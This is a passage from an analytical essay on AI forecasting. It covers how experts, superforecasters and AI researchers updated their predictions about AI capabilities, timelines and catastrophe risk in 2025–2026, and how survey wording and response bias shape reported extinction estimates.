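The survey also showed people updating. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Forecasters moved a long way in the right direction and slightly overshot when the evidence was a number that bore directly on the question, which is very different from how people responded to arguments about extinction.

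### Time horizons in 2026

METR, the testing organisation from the 2023 collaboration's best crux, also measures how long a task AI systems can handle. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon) or four times out of five (the 80% time horizon).

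LEAP asked its members in April and May 2026 how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, against a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

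The experts' median forecast implies that time horizons would grow about 3.2-fold a year. That is close to the pace before 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that growth had since sped up to about tenfold a year. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December. Expecting a slowdown was defensible, since the same post predicted one for 2026 or 2027.

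The slowdown doesn't seem to have come in time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, again tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that proportion still holds, today's 80% horizon is about five hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but all three LEAP medians were probably too low.

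Even extending the trend, the rule that individual XPT forecasters couldn't beat, would have led to an underestimate of AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated early in 2026 that the historical growth rate implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher's own forecasts, only a month old, already felt "much too conservative".

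The LEAP result is little evidence of which group forecasts better, since the experts' and superforecasters' medians were six minutes apart. The groups differ more on when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, this will happen around the start of 2027, and the superforecasters will have been closer. In the XPT, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

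### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

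On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the "most classical and compelling" of the seven prize problems. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

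One panellist noted that, for the proof to count under the LEAP question, the AI's contribution had to be "likely not producible without AI". The proof looks likely to pass that test. According to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and Alpöge relied heavily on Claude. He credited it with brilliant work in the final stage, after he had steered it towards the right framework.

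Official recognition will take longer. The prize rules require publication in a refereed journal or similar, then a wait of at least two years, then broad acceptance among mathematicians (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, 2026). A computer has checked every step of the proof, but the Clay Institute says this alone does not meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the argument (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026). An award before the end of 2028 is therefore impossible. The LEAP question is about solving the problem, not winning the prize, which favours counting the proof now.

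The delay still matters for judging the forecasters. Many panellists gave low forecasts partly because they thought the two-year wait made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. Treating the median of 10% as a measure of how capable forecasters expected AI to be would make them look more mistaken than they were.

The panellists' written reasons are easier to judge. Some thought that current AI could not do creative mathematics, or that a solution would need entirely new kinds of AI system. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Panellists with high forecasts pointed to AI's olympiad medals and to a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They had the better reasons, even though other companies solved the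 problems.

If the proof counts, it distinguishes between individual experts much more than between experts and superforecasters as groups. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 20% chance of such a result by 2027, and another quarter had given at most 3%, so the result favours the first quarter's forecasts over the second's by a factor of at least 6.7. The factor between experts and superforecasters as groups is close to one.

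The 2023 collaboration asked a similar question about famous open problems, and the sceptics, who were less worried about extinction, thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did. If the judges agree that the AI supplied the key pieces of the proof, the result will therefore favour the sceptics by a factor of two. But neither group expected such a breakthrough to change its estimate of extinction risk by much, so by their own forecasts, their disagreement about that risk should stay almost the same.

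## Asking the same people again: how views moved from 2025 to 2026

Scored forecasts show who was right about AI's progress, but not whether people's broader expectations of AI changed as a result. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice.

A panel's median can change even when nobody changes their mind, so it matters that the same people answered both times. Suppose five panellists put the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 12%, so the median is 5%. A year later the two most worried have left, two newcomers have joined who both say 1%, and the other three repeat their old answers. The median is now 2%. Anyone who saw only the two medians would think the panel had become much less worried. Comparing only the three people who answered both times would show no change.

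Asking the same people again doesn't remove every selection effect, because people who keep answering surveys may differ from those who stop. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) describes a panel of 339 experts, but LEAP's first repeated comparison covers 264 people, some of them superforecasters, so at least 75 experts are missing. If the researchers closest to the latest AI systems were too busy to reply, the comparison would miss any changes in their views.

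### The repeated question about 2040

LEAP asked its panellists in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 a change as large as the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

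The Forecasting Research Institute reports these means for people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups moved up, and the superforecasters ended about where the experts had started.

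These averages combine individual changes in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (38%) in 2025 to "technology of the century" (43%) in 2026.

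The rise in each group is probably real, but the narrowing of the gap is less certain. Suppose about 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is roughly what the shares above imply. Each group's rise would then be about three times the typical chance fluctuation in its average. Superforecasters' extra movement would be only about 1.4 times the typical chance fluctuation in the difference between the groups, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

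The two groups may also have influenced each other. LEAP published its first results in November 2025, between the two waves, so a superforecaster could have seen that the experts expected more and moved their own forecasts towards the experts'. The averages would look the same if both groups had changed their forecasts only because they saw AI improve.

The averages also don't show whether people moved far enough. Across the whole expert panel, the mean probability that AI will be at least a technology of the century rose from 63% to 70%, and the mean probability that it will be at least a technology of the millennium rose from 32% to 35%. These figures include people who answered only once, so changes in membership affect them. The increases are modest for a year in which AI advanced quickly, but panellists who had already expected fast progress had little to revise. To identify a failure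 to update, a researcher would have to compare each person's revision with how much the year's results surprised them.

### When they expect AGI

In the same wave, LEAP asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a human to run.

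The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and three-in-four by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Because these dates are conditional, someone who held both expert medians would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s.

In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. The two groups now agree on when AGI will arrive, but LEAP had not asked about AGI in this form before, so we can't tell from these answers whether either group changed its view.

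### Uncertainty and disagreement

A panel's forecasts may be widely spread either because each person is unsure or because the panellists are sure of different things. LEAP separates these explanations on questions where panellists give a range as well as a central estimate.

Suppose two people forecast what share of working hours AI will assist in 2030. Anna thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely, and Ben thinks the same of 20% and 30%. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Anna's mean is 15 and both of her values are 5 away from it, so her variance is 25, and Ben's is too. Their means, 15 and 25, are each 5 away from the overall mean of 20, so the variance between the two people is also 25. Putting all four values together (10, 20, 20 and 30) gives a variance of 50:

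total variance (50) = average individual variance (25) + variance between people's means (25).

Half of the variation is individual uncertainty and half is disagreement. If both people become surer without changing their central estimates, Anna might expect 14% or 16% and Ben 24% or 26%. The average individual variance then falls to 1, and disagreement makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the total. Disagreement can therefore make up a high share of the variation because people are confident, even if their estimates are not far apart.

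Across all questions of this kind in LEAP's first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation among experts and disagreement for 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for 37%.

On the question about working hours, experts were less sure about later years and also disagreed more about them. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The share of this spread that came from individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53% because disagreement grew faster.

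Much of the disagreement is within the groups rather than between them. The median expert expects drugs discovered with AI to bring in 25% of the sales of newly approved American drugs by 2040, and the median superforecaster expects 45%, a gap of 20 points. Among the experts alone, the bottom quarter expect 10% or less and the top quarter expect 50% or more, a gap of at least 40 points. Field of work explains little of this spread. When LEAP compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

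Some of these experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One wrote that nothing since ChatGPT's release would justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called progress over the same period "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

The even split does not carry over to forecasts of extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%. For a yes-or-no event, a person's variance is p × (1 − p), which averages 0.0164 for these two. The variance between them is only 0.00017, so disagreement would account for about 1% of the total, even though one estimate is about eight times the other. The method measures differences in percentage points, and with rare events almost all the variance comes from not knowing whether the event will happen. Panellists also give only three points of each forecast, so LEAP's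 researchers have to assume its shape.

### The risk forecasts of mid-2026

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about catastrophe, using almost the same outcome as the XPT: an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Panellists gave one answer for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

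The table shows the expert medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the two worlds, next to forecasts without a condition.

| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | LEAP experts, no condition | XPT AI experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
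| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The Institute's headline figures for catastrophe include the experts' medians but not the superforecasters' medians or the spread within either group. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether superforecasters in 2026 are still several times less worried than experts about mass death, which is the most useful comparison for judging whether the disagreement has persisted. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about the much milder "major harm event".

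Between the 12% and 5% forecasts, nearly four years passed, different people answered, and LEAP built its question around conditions that the XPT didn't use. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts became less worried. Comparing the unconditional forecasts removes the difference in conditions, but it doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of who answered.

If the XPT experts' 12% risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, reaching mid-2026 safely would lower it only to about 11.5%. News could have had a larger effect. The later panel, LEAP, can't be less worried only because it expects slower progress, since even when its experts assume that AI becomes extraordinarily capable by 2030, they put the risk at 10%, which is lower than the XPT experts' estimate without any such assumption.

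Who was in each group is a better explanation for the gap between the XPT and LEAP experts. In the XPT, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 12% among all the AI experts, but 3% among the fifth of them who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. This fourfold difference within one group is larger than the 2.4-fold difference between the XPT and LEAP experts. LEAP's experts are also less worried about catastrophes in general. They put the chance of one from any cause by 2100 at 10%, compared with 20% among the XPT's experts. Subtracting the AI medians, which is only a rough calculation, leaves about 5 points for all other causes in LEAP and 8 in the XPT. News about AI is unlikely to have made experts less worried about those other causes.

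The two groups of experts give almost the same risk by 2030, at 0.3% and 0.35%. LEAP's figure covers four and a half years and the XPT's covered more than eight, so LEAP's experts see a higher risk per year in the near term. They are less worried overall than the XPT's experts mainly because they see less risk in the decades after 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models, since the best ones have caught up with superforecasters on its standing test. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Careers and team loyalty can't explain this fivefold difference between models, but differences in how the companies trained them might.

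### Agreement about pace and agreement about danger

Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers about AI's impact by 2040 and about when AGI will arrive. If different views of AI's pace had caused most of their disagreement about danger, that disagreement should now be much smaller.

LEAP's own conditional forecasts suggest that pace matters, but not enough. In the first wave, the average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. (These weights are approximate, since *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question really asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario.) Someone with those weights and the experts' median risks for 2100 would need to put the risk in the moderate world at about 4.4% to reach 5% overall:

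0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%.

Now suppose this person sees a year of startling results and raises the probability of the rapid scenario to 50%, shrinking the other two in proportion. Their estimate of the overall risk rises only to about 7%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, double the starting figure. The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave estimates of this outcome that differed by a factor of 5.6. A doubling would close less than half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and only if one side had been certain of rapid progress while the other held a mixed view like this person's.

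This calculation covers progress up to 2030, and people can also disagree about what happens later. But the XPT's forecasts support the same conclusion. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, experts put the risk of extinction at six times the superforecasters' figure. If superforecasters still hold that view of what AGI would do, most of the gap will remain even if they agree with experts about when AGI will arrive.

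In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first.

Forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and LEAP asked when American, British or EU authorities would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Panellists who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Others thought that companies holding back their own models made government action less likely. The median probability of a restriction by 2030 was 50% among both experts and superforecasters, but this doesn't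 show that the two groups had the same reasons.

Experts may disagree about danger partly because they count AI risk differently. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Panellists who gave a higher share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave a lower share treated the other routes as separate. Two people could expect the same pandemic, engineered with some help from AI, and only one of them might count it as AI risk.

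The scale of impact by 2040 has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. LEAP's next wave, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits, with results published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 would be 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress.

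In the same scenario, experts raise their forecast of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, but they also add ten years to their forecast of life expectancy. A superforecaster who moved from level 7 to level 8 may therefore have been thinking about medicine. In LEAP's survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Superforecasters moved further than experts towards expecting a large impact, but they remain more hopeful that it will be good.

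LEAP's catastrophe forecasts so far come from a single wave. A better test would repeat the catastrophe question with the same panellists in 2027 and compare those who had raised their forecasts of progress with those who had not. If those who had raised them had also become more worried, by about as much as their conditional forecasts implied, pace and danger would be connected in the way the panellists say.

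### Public changes of mind

A few people who write about AI also publicly revised their views in 2026. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his forecasts and concluded that he had been too cautious. He still thought he had identified the right causes of progress, but the abilities he had expected by the end of 2026 if trends continued had arrived early. In his review, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

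Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and doubted that they were the right tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were now close. He had thought the models were poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but changed his mind when they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He had also been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he saw their progress up close and may have had a stake in it.

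Each man changed his mind about what AI can do after a clear result contradicted something he had written down. This kind of evidence has moved forecasters throughout these studies. Neither revision was about the probability of catastrophe, for which no such result exists.

Other well-known figures have not changed their views. LeCun was still a sceptic in 2026, three years after the Toronto debate, and Yampolskiy's estimate, already 99.99%, can hardly rise.

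Examples like these are a poor guide to how common changes of mind are, because people who reverse a published opinion have more reason to write about it than people whose views stayed the same. In LEAP, where everyone answered, including those whose views hadn't changed, about three-quarters of the panellists ended within one level of where they started.

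## Surveys of AI researchers: who answers, and how wording changes the answer

Organisers chose most of the experts in the tournaments and panels, and there were never more than a few hundred of them. Surveys can reach thousands of AI researchers, but most of those invited don't reply. Respondents spend a few minutes on questions that XPT participants discussed for months, so small changes in wording may alter their answers.

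The best-known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace's team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Of the people contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied.

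### Four wordings of one question

Each respondent saw one of the first three questions in this table, chosen at random. Everyone saw the last one.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
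| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects (e.g. human extinction), assuming AI surpasses people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second question describes a special case of the first, in which AI wipes people out after they lose control of it, so the second probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer to it was twice as high and the mean was three points higher. The smaller 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the outcome easier for respondents to picture.

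The medians make this effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is likely to be 5% or 10% and unlikely to be 7%. The share who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the second question, but that was enough to raise the share above half and double the median.

When respondents answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same even though the answers have shifted. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median was 5% both times.

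The last question had the lowest mean, although it assumes extremely capable AI and arguably covers more outcomes than the others. Its format may explain this, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and so saw the alternatives.

Researchers disagreed widely with one another, however the question was worded. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, probably from 1% to 20%. The ratio between those two figures is larger than the ratio between the forecasts of the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

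### Earlier dates, but the same risk

The combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2022 was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 13 years earlier, 2047. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the 2022 survey. Authors from the two original conferences gave a date within about three months of the other authors' date, so the added venues don't explain the earlier date. The survey did not track individuals, so it can't show how many people changed their minds.

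Wording affected these dates more than it affected the extinction estimates. The date was 2047 when the survey asked about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when it asked about machines that could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The form of the question also mattered. The combined answer was 17 years away among respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

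This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop since 2022. The drop still seems real, because each survey combined answers to both forms of the question, and even the later of the 2023 survey's two dates was earlier than the 2022 survey's combined date.

Some of the forecasts were much too late. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 27 years to reach a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years later, in November 2026, although Alpöge guided Claude through part of the work.

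Researchers now expected powerful AI 13 years sooner, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, unchanged since 2016. The LEAP forecasts also suggest that people's views on how fast AI will progress are only loosely related to their views on how dangerous it is.

The 2024 survey could show whether this pattern continued. In July 2025 Grace wrote, in reply to a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that its results should be out soon. They were still unpublished in late March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market that depends on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), promised to extend its deadline.

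### The charge of alarmist bias

Several AI researchers told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them presupposed the danger, and he objected to being asked to assume that AI will one day outdo people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

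Grace replied that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting it. She adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

A more serious objection is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and another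 5% who skipped that question were the least worried.

Grace's team also compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face had suspected, but those who did were about as worried as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply. Those who did gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction, so more replies from this group would have made the results more alarming.

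These checks can't rule out a bias large enough to affect the headline figure. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only half of all invited researchers would have done so, response rates of 17% among that half and 13% among the rest would produce roughly the published figure. Dietterich shows that some people do refuse because of their views, and 2 of the 12 non-respondents who explained themselves when invited to in the 2024 survey gave reasons of this kind.

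A response bias large enough to explain the whole gap between researchers and superforecasters is much less plausible. About a quarter of respondents put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, so the true median could be 1% only if researchers who gave higher estimates were about three times as likely to reply as those who didn't. Grace's best evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI.

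One table in the published paper seems to contradict this defence. It shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. But another table shows a median answer of 5% for the first group on the same question. The 71% and the 5% median can't both be right if they describe the same people, so neither table is a safe basis for judging how much the keenest respondents affected the results.

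### The single greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in an online archive, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished, and the analysis covers 4,260 people.

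Respondents answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words, and only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4% worried most about keeping AI aligned or under control, and 1% about human disempowerment. Counting these two groups as worried about existential risk would raise its share to at most 8.4%.

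This is consistent with a median probability of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction can still name election misinformation as the greater worry if they think it is almost certain to be widespread. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, but most insure against it.

Where the two surveys covered similar topics, their results largely agreed. In Grace's survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario listed, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools. About 68% of Grace's respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the London survey, 87%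 thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Some respondents in Field's much smaller survey likewise wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously but thought that others overstated them.

The London result raises a doubt about how firmly researchers hold the 5% estimate. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would probably put extinction first. Researchers may have given a number they don't fully believe, but the result is only weak evidence of this, because people often don't rank their worries by expected deaths.

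O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and for hiding how uncertain those researchers are. A single percentage can hide a lot of uncertainty. But the 3% figure comes from a question that allowed only one answer, so it leaves out any researchers who see a real risk of extinction but worry more about something else.

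Self-selection may also have affected the London survey, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge. Its response rate was lower than that of Grace's survey, and they did not compare respondents with non-respondents. Grace's survey has better evidence on who replied.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from an experiment on the public that the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report a difference of nearly the same size for risks from AI, and say that the participants were college graduates.

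The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Someone who really believed the second would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 790,000 to reach the first. The examples included the chance of being killed by lightning, given as 1 in 300,000, so the typical person who saw them judged extinction 50 times less likely than death by lightning.

The experiment changed two things at once. The examples may have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards the tiny numbers people had just read. The format may also have mattered, because percentages bring to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100, whereas the "1 in X" form lets people express "very unlikely" by adding zeros. Neither answer is clearly the true one, since most of these people probably had no settled credence and made up a number that seemed to suit the scale in front of them.

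Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on AI researchers. AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect a smaller effect. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million and who wanted to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be rounded versions of tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk had presumably come across more examples of rare events, yet they gave similar or higher estimates.

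The first two arguments work well against the idea that researchers believed the risk was tiny and reported it badly, but less well if researchers, like the public, had no settled estimate to report. The third has a different weakness, because people who read about AI risk also see other people's estimates, many of them between 5% and 50%, and these can act as anchors too.

Wording also clearly affected the same researchers' answers about dates, so technical training does not protect people from such effects in general. Even long practice may not protect them. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned participants gave very different conditional forecasts for the same pair of AI disasters in the quick and slow versions of the question.

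The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030, so it is unlikely that they gave 3% for 2100 only because they were thinking in whole percentages. LEAP may provide a direct test, since one of its researchers told Bouchard in 2025 that the panel would include experiments on how question framing affects answers.

### When a vote share became a probability

LEAP, too, has had a measurement problem. As first released in November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" would best describe AI progress by 2030. The experts had in fact estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" at the end of 2030.

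An example shows why the two numbers differ. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she should expect, on average, is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would mean that the expert saw only about a 16% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who thought panellists would choose at random could also answer 23%, whatever they expected from AI.

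The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, as the blogger titotal points out. LEAP uses squared error, so the expert in the example would do best to give her average, 26%. Under a rule based on absolute error, she would do best to give her median, which is 10% because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid. Few panellists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question of how probable each scenario was.

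Bouchard pointed out the problem in November 2025, and titotal then raised it with the Forecasting Research Institute. By 2 December the Institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Even with the description corrected, we can't tell which question each person had in mind.

The Institute's researchers asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this and suggests asking for the probability as well, so that researchers learn what people believe and still have forecasts they can score. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It still asks for a forecast of a vote, and the panel could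 be wrong.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, which could lead people to expect more. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours suggest that AI can already do the programming part, but they are not evidence about the robots. The survey could still have offered a scenario with almost no progress, which would have shown how many panellists shared Bouchard's view.

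The mistake affected one of 18 questions. LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe came from separate questions, so the fall from the XPT experts' 12% to the LEAP experts' 5% does not depend on the mistake.

### How much of the gap could be measurement

Comparisons between surveys are the most vulnerable to these problems. The 5% median in Grace's survey covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and two of the survey's three extinction questions have no deadline. AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of what the respondents had in mind. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance they gave of the human population falling below 5,000 by 2100. The 13-fold difference between the two figures is therefore a poor measure of how far the groups disagree.

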